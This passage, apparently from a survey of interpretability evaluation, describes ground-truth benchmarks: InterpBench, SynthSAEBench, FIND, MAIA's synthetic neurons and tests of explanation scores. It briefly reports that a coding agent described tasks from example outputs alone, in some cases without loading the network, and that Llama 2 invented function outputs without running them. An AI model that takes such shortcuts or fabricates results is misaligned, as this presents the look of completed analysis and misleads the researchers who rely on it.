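They published the trained models but ran out of time to check whether any neurons had become polysemantic. Tasks that share a layer may not share neurons, because InterpBench's MLP layers are four times as wide as the residual stream, which could be enough room for each task to have its own.

They had also hoped to train SAEs on these models, and they point out that a failure to find the expected features would be hard to interpret. The SAE could be bad, or SIIT could have failed to put those features there. A tester with debug symbols can usually settle such a question by reading the machine code, but here the tester would have to study the network with the same kinds of methods that are being tested.

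Anders and Garriga-Alonso also reviewed the original tasks and found that some did not work as intended and others were "pure memorization". They considered only five of the public models robust. Those five include `frac_prevs` and the bracket model, the two that did worst when Gupta and colleagues ablated all of each model's unused components.

### Adding descriptions in words

Gupta and colleagues did not consider InterpBench suitable for judging descriptions in natural language. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) have since added reference descriptions for 84 of the models. They traced each component in the circuit back to the variable it implements in the RASP program, then wrote a sentence about its role and gave it one of five tags, such as "indicator" for a component that detects a property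 of a token. For the first MLP layer of the `frac_prevs` model, they wrote that it computes whether the token at each position is x. Working from the code avoids errors like the one in TracrBench's prime test, where the description does not match the program.

The resulting benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, covers 163 components, or about two per circuit. Khan and colleagues used it to test language model agents on explaining a given circuit. For each component, the agent observes its activations, proposes a role, designs an intervention to test the proposal, and tries again if the test fails.

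On the `frac_prevs` model, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that the first MLP layer's output differed greatly between x and other tokens but hardly at all among the others. It proposed that the layer detects x, then replaced the layer's output on an x with its output on a c. The result changed by 97% of the full difference. The agent's final description closely matched the reference.

| Model behind the agent | Correct tag | Quality of component descriptions | Correct description of the task |
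|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The tags are easier to guess than they seem, because three of them apply only to MLP layers and two only to attention heads. A rule that always chose the most common tag for the component's type would be right 64% of the time, based on the number of components with each tag. That is nearly as good as Qwen's result.

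An agent can also describe the whole task correctly by working it out from the example inputs and outputs it sees, rather than from the network. Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks without the steps they had prescribed. It described the task correctly as often as their own agent did, but it carried out a causal test in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network.

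The component descriptions are therefore the most relevant result for feature labels, and their best score is 0.59 out of 1. Two language models graded each description as wrong, partly correct or correct, and the lower grade counted. The grades agreed substantially with those of human judges. Many low scores came from incomplete tests. For instance, an agent studying the spam detector claimed that an MLP layer gathers information from earlier tokens, then ran an experiment that could neither confirm nor refute this.

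Khan and colleagues also tested three of the agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. They used their own interventions to work out reference roles for the circuit's ten components, and three people graded the agents' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions were correct for eight components and partly correct for two. GPT-5.4's were correct for six and partly correct for three. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best description score on the benchmark, but here its descriptions were correct for one component and partly correct for two.

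Ten components from one circuit are a small sample, but Gemini often made the mistake of judging a component important because its activity was related to the answer, even though interventions showed that the component had little effect. InterpBench's strictness term trains components outside the circuit to hardly respond to the input, so a test on an InterpBench model is probably much less likely to reveal this mistake than a test on a real model.

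## Toy models and synthetic activations with planted features

Researchers can plant features at a finer level than InterpBench's heads and layers. In a toy model, they put the features into the data and train a small network, which stores some of them and may drop others. With synthetic activations, they choose the feature directions and add them up to generate vectors without a network.

The list of planted features in a toy model describes the data, so the experimenter still has to check which of them the network stores. This check is unnecessary for synthetic activations, because they contain exactly what the experimenter put in.

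### Toy models, where a network decides what to store

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out to show that superposition really occurs in neural networks. The input to their toy model is a list of numbers x, with one number per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to reconstruct it:

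h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants called the bias. Each column of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, explains that the training error weights each feature by its importance, which can differ between features.

In one example, the network has only two dimensions for five features of different importance. What it stores depends on the sparsity:

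| Sparsity | Features stored | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| none | the two most important | at right angles |
| 80% | the four most important | two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% | all five | a pentagon |

The ReLU lets two features share a line by pointing in opposite directions. Suppose their columns have length 1 and there is no bias. If only one feature is active, at 0.8, the network computes 0.8 for it and −0.8 for the other, and the ReLU turns −0.8 into the correct value of 0. If the other is active too, at 0.5, the two partly cancel and the outputs are 0.3 and 0. Such errors are rare when the features are sparse. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at 0.8 also adds 0.8 × cos 72° ≈ 0.25 to the value computed for each neighbour. A negative bias can remove this unwanted contribution.

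A list of planted features can also mislead a tester. The network trained on dense features stores only two of the five, so a method that finds just those two is right, but an answer key with all five would give it a recall of 40%. In a toy model, the tester can correct the key by reading W, because a column with near-zero length means the network doesn't store that feature.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They planted 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time, and made them all equally frequent and important. In narrow networks, the columns of W still split into two groups, one with lengths near zero and one with clearly larger lengths. Nothing about the dropped features set them apart in advance. To count the stored ones, Guo and colleagues used the column lengths s:

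r = (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)² / (s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + … + sₙ⁴)

If 2,000 columns have length 1 and the rest have length 0, r is 2,000² / 2,000 = 2,000.

Dropping a feature adds a fixed amount of error, while storing it causes interference that shrinks as the network gets wider. Storing every feature is therefore worthwhile above a certain width. Guo and colleagues found that this width grows roughly in proportion to E·log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. Here that is 50 × log 200 ≈ 265, multiplied by an unspecified constant. When some features were more frequent than others, the network kept the frequent ones first and needed more width to store every feature.

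Once the tester has checked W, a toy model can provide more than a list of features. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses one to test a method that splits a network's weights into mechanisms. The expected answer has one matrix per feature, containing that feature's column from W and zeros elsewhere, because the network uses a column only when its feature is active. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a measure of how tightly the features are packed, calculated as the number of dimensions divided by the sum of the squared weights. If the stored columns have length 1, the pentagon's five features have 2/5 = 0.4 dimensions each.

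These answers depend on treating each input number as a feature. Elhage and colleagues had trouble defining the term for ordinary networks. Of the three definitions they considered, they preferred the one that counts a property as a feature if a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it. Like the overlapping variables in compressed Tracr models, the toy model shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

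### SynthSAEBench, where no network is involved

SAE researchers often test new designs on synthetic activations, but many of these tests have used fewer than ten independent features, and most papers have built their own data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, offer a larger standard version, released in February 2026. Each activation vector a is a sum of known directions:

a = c₁·d₁ + c₂·d₂ + … + cₙ·dₙ + b = Dᵀc + b

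This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, except that the experimenter has chosen the directions d and the activities c. The standard benchmark has 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions. A program generates each vector in four steps:

1. It draws which features fire. The most common fires in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%, and some tend to fire together.
2. It gives each firing feature a random strength, on average between 4 and 5.
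3. It switches off features that break the rules of a hierarchy, and adjusts the strength of the others in it.
4. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant vector b.

The hierarchy consists of 128 trees of 85 features each (a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren), or 10,880 features in total. A feature can fire only if its parent does, and at most one of four siblings can fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare this to the way a golden retriever is always a dog and a dog is never a bird. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. On average, 34 features are active.

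Some of the settings imitate real models. The vectors are about as long as those in one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the feature most similar to it, where 0 means the directions are perpendicular. The paper estimates that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's open models. It recommends training SAEs with only 4,096 learned features, fewer than the number planted, because SAEs for language models probably also learn fewer features than the models have. Researchers call an SAE's learned features latents, which helps distinguish them from the planted ones.

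### Scoring directions and firing

SynthSAEBench has two main scores for comparing an SAE with the truth. One is the mean correlation coefficient, which despite its name is an average of absolute cosine similarities. It pairs each latent with a different planted feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible.

Suppose the true directions lie in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and an SAE has learned directions at 10, 110 and 200 degrees. These are the cosines without their signs:

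| Learned direction | True 0° | True 120° | True 240° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 110° | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 200° | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

The best pairing matches 10° with 0°, 110° with 120° and 200° with 240°, for a score of (0.98 + 0.98 + 0.77) / 3 ≈ 0.91. The direction at 200° is more similar to 0° than to 240°, but pairing those two would leave 10° with 240° and lower the average to 0.86.

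The 0.94 in the bottom row is misleading. The direction at 200° points almost exactly away from the feature at 0°, and a latent with that direction can't represent the feature because its activity can't be negative. An SAE with directions at 60°, 180° and 300° would get a perfect score of 1, although each is the exact opposite of a true direction.

High scores are also easy to get in the plane, because any direction in it has a cosine of at least 0.87 with one of the three true directions, ignoring sign. In SynthSAEBench, a random direction's best match would have a cosine of only about 0.15, so a score of 0.7 there is well above chance.

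The other score measures whether latents fire at the right times. It treats each latent as a detector for the planted feature with the most similar direction and calculates its F1. For example, if a feature fires in 100 samples and its latent fires in 120, including 90 of those 100, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and F1 is about 0.82. The SAE's score is the average over all latents. This score is more relevant to labelling, since a labelling method usually works from the texts on which a latent fires. If a latent fires at the wrong times, those texts would be misleading examples even if its direction is accurate.

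### Behaviours that SynthSAEBench reproduces

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on the data. They differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents low:

- A standard SAE has a penalty on total activity.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of inputs.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent.
- A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activations from its first 128 latents alone, and again from its first 512, its first 2,048 and all 4,096.
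- A Matching Pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next.

The results match several findings from language models. Matryoshka SAEs scored best against the planted features even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but scored badly against the planted features. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed about equally well. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall and lowered precision.

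No SAE had an F1 above about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct answers for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the information was in the activations. SAEs also do worse than such classifiers on language models.

Because the feature directions were known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could also investigate the Matching Pursuit result. They varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, which changes how much the features overlap. With more overlap, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better, but their truth scores fell. The SAEs seem to have used accidental similarities between directions to improve reconstruction without learning the features. In a language model, where the true features are unknown, the better reconstruction would have looked like progress.

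These matches are reasonable evidence that the benchmark can compare types of SAE. They are weaker evidence that its features resemble a language model's, because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge they could not set these values from real data. Their model also leaves out features that take more than one direction to represent.

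The paper describes the benchmark as a lower bound, on the grounds that an SAE that fails when every feature is a single direction is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument holds only if the synthetic data are not harder than a language model's activations in some other way.

### Good reconstruction without the planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made their synthetic data simpler in most respects. They planted 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions and let them fire independently, about 20 at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones to match the data.

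They trained BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, and a fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every single input. For each planted feature, they then found the latent with the most similar direction. The table shows the share of features recovered:

| SAE type | All features equally frequent | Some features much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

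When the features had equal frequencies, only 3 of the 3,200 had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. Yet the reconstructions from the SAEs that failed still captured between 67% and 73% of the variation in the activations (the explained variance), which researchers would usually consider fairly good.

An SAE can reconstruct activations with the wrong features. Suppose the three true directions in the plane are again at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the SAE learns directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. A feature at 0 degrees with an activity of 1 is exactly the sum of the latents at 60 and 300 degrees, each with an activity of 1. The reconstruction is perfect, but every latent is at least 60 degrees from the feature.

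Combining two latents takes one more than using the true direction, so a limit on activity should favour the true direction. But with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, there are many more ways to combine latents into roughly the right vector. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on every input allows fewer of these combinations.

When feature frequencies varied, they ranged from about 6 in 100 samples to 3 in a million, and the SAEs recovered mostly the common features. Under this distribution, the most frequent 9% of features produce about 59% of all firings, so an SAE can explain much of the variance by learning only those. Most of the planted features would then have no learned counterpart for a labelling method to label.

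The directions in this experiment are unusually crowded. A formula from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gives a typical similarity of about 0.36 between a feature and its closest neighbour, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. They calculate that the similarity would stay below 0.1 in a model with 6,000 dimensions, even with ten trillion features. Crowding may therefore be less of a problem in language models, although their features are surely not independent. But crowding can't fully explain the failures, since TopK recovered nearly everything from the same data when frequencies were equal.

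Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four. This conflicts with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that Matryoshka did best, though they did not test TopK. The two teams used different training settings and metrics, and their results don't settle which type of SAE finds the true features best, even though those features are known.

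It is also unclear whether TopK's advantage extends to language models. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values did nearly as well as fully trained ones on the usual benchmarks. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the simplified data. They may be right, but they also argue that these benchmarks can't show whether an SAE has learned the true features, so the results can't establish that TopK failed to learn them.

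### Checking the benchmarks themselves

Language model researchers usually compare SAEs using SAEBench, a suite of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) used SynthSAEBench to check whether these tests reward SAEs that find the true features.

He trained 35 SAEs, five types at seven sparsity levels, and added four artificial ones. Three were controls that should do badly. Two had random weights, and the third was a trained SAE with its output directions shuffled among the latents. The fourth was an oracle that used the first 4,096 true directions and their exact activities, so both of its truth scores were 1.

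Chanin then built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests:

- Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a property from only a few latents. A synthetic task might ask whether feature 1,347 is firing.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most for detecting one of several related classes, and checks that the other classes are still detectable.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data in which two features always occur together, then removes latents to stop it from relying on the wrong one.

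If a test works, SAEs with higher truth scores should also do better on the test. The table gives the rank correlation between the two scores across the 35 trained SAEs, where 1 means they rank the SAEs in the same order and −1 means they rank them in reverse order. The number of latents is how many the classifier uses or the test removes.

| Test | Latents | Correlation with matched cosine | Correlation with firing F1 |
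|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracked the matched cosine reasonably well, and better, at 0.82, on tasks that combined several features. But it could hardly separate the better SAEs. With 16 latents, almost all of them were more than 99% accurate on single features, even though their matched cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

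TPP did not track either truth score at its usual setting of 10 latents. Its correlation with the matched cosine was higher, at 0.42, in what was supposed to be a negative control, where the tasks involved rare features that the SAEs were too small to cover. SCR looks acceptable at its usual setting, but it ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR.

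The audit's result also depends on the synthetic data. Chanin repeated the audit on three variants of SynthSAEBench, in which features fired more often, less often or with more variable strength. Across the variants, SCR's correlation with the matched cosine ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. These numbers are very rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs. Still, they suggest that a test can pass on one plausible set of features and fail on another.

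The two truth scores also diverge as more latents become active. The latents then tend to fire when they shouldn't, which lowers the F1, while the matched cosine stays level or rises. An SAE's quality therefore can't be reduced to a single number, even when the experimenter knows every feature. Chanin counts a test as successful if it tracks either score, which is a lenient standard.

### Planted directions have no names

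SAEBench also scores automated labels with a detection test, in which a language model uses a latent's label to pick out the texts that activate the latent. Chanin could not check this test against the planted features, because the test needs features that correspond to concepts in natural language, and the planted features don't. Feature 1,347, for example, is a random vector with a known frequency and a known place in a tree, but it has no meaning that a label could get right or wrong.

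Synthetic activations give the exact direction of each planted feature and record every time it is active. Their most important limit for testing labels is that the features have no names. The features also have no effects to describe, because the vectors aren't fed into a network. A toy model does have outputs, but its features are unnamed too, since they are just positions in a list of numbers.

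Test cases with known descriptions need a different kind of construction, because assigning words to the directions (for example, "dog" to feature 1,347) isn't enough. A labelling method also needs texts in which the feature is active, so the tester would have to write or choose texts that fit the word. The test would then show whether a language model can recognise texts about dogs, which doesn't require the synthetic vector.

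Chanin could still try two of the bad controls on a real SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where the labelling test does work. He took three measurements for each version, with 200 latents at a time:

| SAE | Labelling score | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Output directions shuffled | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights, equally many active latents | 0.694 | 0.291 |

RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model's answers, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. Shuffling the latents' directions ruined the RAVEL score but left the labelling score unchanged, because the labelling test checks only when a latent fires. After shuffling, a latent that fires on loud sounds still does so, but it writes some other latent's direction into the activations. The label "loud sounds" still predicts when the latent is active, but switching the latent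 on would not make the model write about loud sounds.

The score is at least repeatable. Five runs on a larger SAE for the same model averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. But a consistent test can still give high scores to the wrong thing, and the labels had no planted answer that could reveal such an error.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B and required its output directions to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The labels for its latents were 88% accurate at predicting which texts activated each latent, compared with 90% for a fully trained SAE and 50% for guessing. This resembles Heap and colleagues' result with randomised networks, except that here the language model was fully trained. Only the SAE's output directions were restricted, so it could still learn when its latents should fire.

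## Test neurons and functions whose correct description is known in words

Planted directions lack names because they are random vectors. Experimenters can avoid this problem by first choosing a description, such as "road transport", and then building a function or neuron that behaves accordingly. A labelling method then has to recover the description from the behaviour.

Early test sets of this kind were small. OpenAI's 2023 study included 19 "neuron puzzles", synthetic neurons for testing explanations, with a human baseline from one person. With 19 puzzles, a method that solves 15 may be no better than one that solves 12.

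### Functions described by code or by a concept

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built a much larger benchmark of more than 2,000 functions:

- 1,000 numeric functions, such as |x| or ax + b. Some add random noise or have an interval where the usual rule doesn't apply, and in others a small neural network approximates the formula.
- 1,000 string functions, such as reversing a word or replacing one letter with another. Most combine operations, so that "apple" might become "elppb".
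- 200 entity functions, which take a word and return a number for how closely it relates to a concept, such as "plants and botany". Sixty of them respond to either of two concepts, in imitation of polysemantic neurons.
- Relation functions, which map a word to a fact about it, such as a country to its capital. Some have an exception, for example returning "undefined" for every country in South America.

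The numeric and string functions are mostly ordinary code, so the code is the correct answer. The concepts and relations come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A short program can't decide whether a garden has to do with botany, so Schwettmann and colleagues gave each rule to Vicuna-13B, an open language model, and used its answers as the function's output. For an entity function, Vicuna has to answer 1 if the word is associated with the concept and 0 if it isn't. The function returns

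s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities Vicuna gives to the two answers. If p₁ is 0.6 and p₀ is 0.2, the output is 0.75.

Vicuna follows the descriptions well, though not perfectly. In a check, people listed ten related words for each of the 140 single concepts. The functions returned an average of 0.85 for these words, compared with 0.08 for words that belonged to other concepts.

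### Finding the rule by asking questions

The method under test can't see the code or Vicuna's instructions. It chooses inputs, reads the outputs and writes a description when it has enough evidence. In one example, GPT-4 investigated the "road transport" function. It began with everyday words such as "cat" and "house", found that only "car" scored high, and then tried other vehicles. These are some of the outputs:

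| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| car | 0.98 |
| bus | 0.98 |
| motorcycle | 0.95 |
| scooter | 0.54 |
| bicycle | 0.41 |
| train | 0.13 |
| airplane | 0.001 |

GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. This is close, but a train is also a ground vehicle and scored only 0.13. The official description isn't exact either, since bicycles travel by road. "Motor vehicles on roads" would fit these outputs better than either description.

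### Scoring code and descriptions

For a numeric function f, the method also writes code g that should give the same results. Schwettmann and colleagues calculate the error for inputs from −128 to 128 and count anything below 0.1 as a success:

error = average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)²

A wrong answer can pass this rule. In another example, the function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 near x = 5.7. GPT-4's measurements showed the drop there, but it wrote that the function falls between −6 and 0. Its code is wrong from about −5 to 6, which is the only interesting part of the range. The formula still gives an error of only about 0.04, because the two functions agree almost everywhere else.

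To score a description in words, a second language model reads it along with three input-output pairs, only one of which comes from the function, and picks the pair that fits. Each function has ten such questions, and guessing would score 0.33. If a relation has an exception, two of the ten questions are about it, so a method that missed the exception for South America could still get the other eight right.

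For entity functions, the second model chooses between single words, such as "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU" for a function about Greek mythology. It would also choose "Athena" if the label were "ancient history". Schwettmann and colleagues found this test more sensitive to small differences than asking a model to grade a description directly, but they acknowledge that vague descriptions can still score well.

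The table gives the results when each model chose all its own inputs:

| Model | Numeric, code | Strings, code | Strings, words | Entities, words | Relations, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

The scoring method greatly affects the results. GPT-4 wrote matching code for only 23% of the string functions, while its descriptions of the same functions scored 0.82. Llama 2 often made up a function's outputs without running it, and most of its scores for descriptions were no better than chance.

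GPT-4's main difficulty with entity functions was finding relevant inputs. Testing words such as "apple", "dog" and "car" doesn't help identify a function that responds to arachnids. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten words to start with, two of them related to the concept, its score rose from 0.56 to 0.89. Letting it run further tests of its own did not improve its score on entities, but raised its score on relations from 0.74 to 0.92.

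Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that their best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The models date from 2023, and newer ones would probably do much better.

FIND is still a useful example of a test where the correct descriptions are known in words, but it leaves out much of the labelling problem. A method gets one function at a time and can query it freely, so it never has to find a unit inside a network or separate it from overlapping units. Vicuna is a real network, but the test does not use its internal activations.

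### Artificial neurons that detect objects in images

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, used a similar approach for images. Their agent, MAIA, is based on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. To label a neuron, MAIA looks at the images that activate it most, generates or edits other images to test possible descriptions, and writes a final description.

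"A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent" tests its agent, MAIA, on 85 synthetic neurons built so that the correct descriptions are known. Some respond to one concept, such as "stripes", and some to either of two, such as "trains or instruments". Others respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog only if the image also contains a leash.

The words come from a collection of about 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for neurons in seven real vision models, so the vocabulary is more realistic than FIND's. To turn a description into a neuron, Rott Shaham and colleagues gave the words to Grounded DINO, a model that finds objects matching a text. The neuron's activation is Grounded DINO's confidence that the object is present. A second model, SAM, outlines the object to show MAIA which part of the image the neuron responded to.

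Human judges saw the correct answer, such as "tail", and two proposed labels, such as "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals", and chose the better match. The labels came from MAIA; from MILAN, an earlier method that uses only the images that activate a neuron most; and from human experts, who used MAIA's tools to label a quarter of the neurons.

| Comparison | Share of judgements for the first |
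|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 73% |
| Human experts against MILAN | 83% |
| MAIA against human experts | 53% |

MAIA was clearly better than MILAN. The comparison with the experts covers only about 21 neurons, too few to conclude that MAIA was better than they were. The scores are also relative. The judges had to choose one label even if both were wrong, so the results don't show how many of MAIA's labels were correct.

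Rott Shaham and colleagues checked by hand that Grounded DINO and SAM could reliably find every concept in the set. They acknowledge that this excludes some features real neurons respond to, such as edges, or the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flower petals share with bicycle tyres. Such features are also hard to put into words, so the set probably leaves out many of the hardest labelling problems.

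These neurons also combine concepts in an artificial way. If an image contains both concepts of an "either/or" neuron, the activation is the average of their two values. For a neuron that responds to dogs or cars, an image with a dog at 0.8 would give an activation of 0.8, but adding a car at 0.4 would lower it to 0.6. An ordinary neuron adds up its inputs, so one that responds to both would usually become more active when the car is added.

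*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used MAIA with a newer model to label 100 hidden neurons in each of two image classifiers, at a cost of about $65 and $116. On the first attempt, MAIA failed to describe roughly 10 neurons in one classifier and 20 in the other. A test should count missing descriptions as failures, because otherwise a method could improve its score by skipping difficult neurons.

### Using known neurons to test the scores

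Neurons whose concept is known can also show whether a prediction score rates correct labels above incorrect ones. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng used such neurons to compare 18 scores.

Their example of the problem is a neuron that fires on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the label, and precision is the share of fitting images that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

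| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the correct label is "pet", recall gives "animal" the same score, and precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same score. Only IoU scores "pet" higher than every other label.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general checks. One removes the concept from a random half of the inputs that contain it, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The other adds the concept to random inputs until twice as many have it, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good score should fall in both cases, and they required it to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. They tested neurons in image and language models, including some hidden neurons.

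Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Recall, precision, accuracy and AUROC were among those that failed.

Most of the failures occur when a concept is rare. Suppose a neuron fires on one input in 1,000 and its label fits all of those inputs. If the label also fits an equal number of other inputs, it is wrong about half of the inputs it describes, and F1 falls by a third. But those errors are about a thousandth of all the inactive inputs, so AUROC falls by less than 0.001. This matters for SAE features, most of which are inactive on almost every input.

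Correlation also fails when half the test inputs are those that activate the neuron most strongly and half are random, as in OpenAI's original study. It detected the overly broad label for 99.9% of neurons with ordinary random sampling, but only 60% with this mixture. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why some of OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations had fairly low F1 scores in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023).

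Their criticism also applies to one of MAIA's tests. Besides using human judges, Rott Shaham and colleagues generated images from each label and compared the neuron's activation on those images and on unrelated ones. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this kind of score favours labels that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs, pictures of poodles will activate it as much as pictures of other breeds, so the label "poodles" can score as high as "dogs".

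A simulated neuron in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows another difficulty with rare concepts. Its unnamed concept is present in 0.2% of inputs. The neuron's activation averages 1 when the concept is present (standard deviation 0.2) and 0 when it is absent (standard deviation 0.5). A sample of 1,000 inputs would contain the concept only about twice, so any score would depend heavily on chance. Inputs without the concept are so much more common that they would also produce about 96% of the activations above 1. A labelling method that used only the strongest activations would probably miss the concept.

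### Ranking scores on neurons with a known class

Passing both checks doesn't guarantee that a score is good. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a second test, mostly on output neurons. They scored every candidate label against every neuron and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored highest. With 1,000 classes, there are a million pairs, and only 1,000 are correct. A perfect result is 1, and random scores give a result close to 0.

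| Score | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| AUROC | 0.77 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Correlation, half strongest inputs | 0.66 |

Correlation did best. Cosine similarity did nearly as well, but it depends on a neuron's average activation, which doesn't matter in itself because the next layer can compensate for it. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one of the networks, the result for cosine similarity fell below 0.05, while the other scores did not change.

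Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too strongly on this ranking, because output neurons may differ from hidden ones. Training pushes each output neuron towards a single class, and that class is always among the candidate labels. A hidden neuron may be polysemantic or respond to a visual pattern that has no name, in which case every candidate is wrong. A score that reliably identifies the correct label when it is among the candidates might not reveal when all of them are wrong.

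The failures on the two checks are better evidence about hidden neurons, because some of the tested neurons were hidden and the problem with rare concepts follows from the mathematics of the scores, whatever the kind of unit. These results are a good reason not to use recall or AUROC as the only score for a hidden feature, but they are weaker evidence that correlation is the best choice.

### A language model trained with named concepts

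Instead of testing on output neurons, researchers could train a language model so that many of its internal units have names from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. They attached the names in four steps:

1. A system called Atlas extracted hundreds of millions of short tags from millions of documents.
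2. It merged them into a library of more than 33,000 concepts.
3. Madsen and colleagues trained an annotator to mark which concepts occur in each chunk of a text, and used it on more than a trillion tokens.
4. They trained the language model on these annotations as well as on the text itself, with a separate direction for each concept.

The concept directions are in a module between the last transformer layer and the output. The module adds them together, so the score of each possible next token divides exactly into contributions from the concepts and a remainder:

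score of token y = c₁(d₁·w) + c₂(d₂·w) + … + r·w

Each c is how active a concept is, each d is the concept's direction, w is the vector of output weights for token y, and r is whatever the concepts do not capture. If a concept has an activity of 2 and d·w is 0.5, it adds 1 to the token's score. Changing c shows how the concept affects the output.

Steerling-8B is far more realistic than the other test cases with known words. Madsen and colleagues report that its average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But the named directions are all at the end of the network. The transformer layers before them still have unlabelled neurons, and the library has no names for the remainder r.

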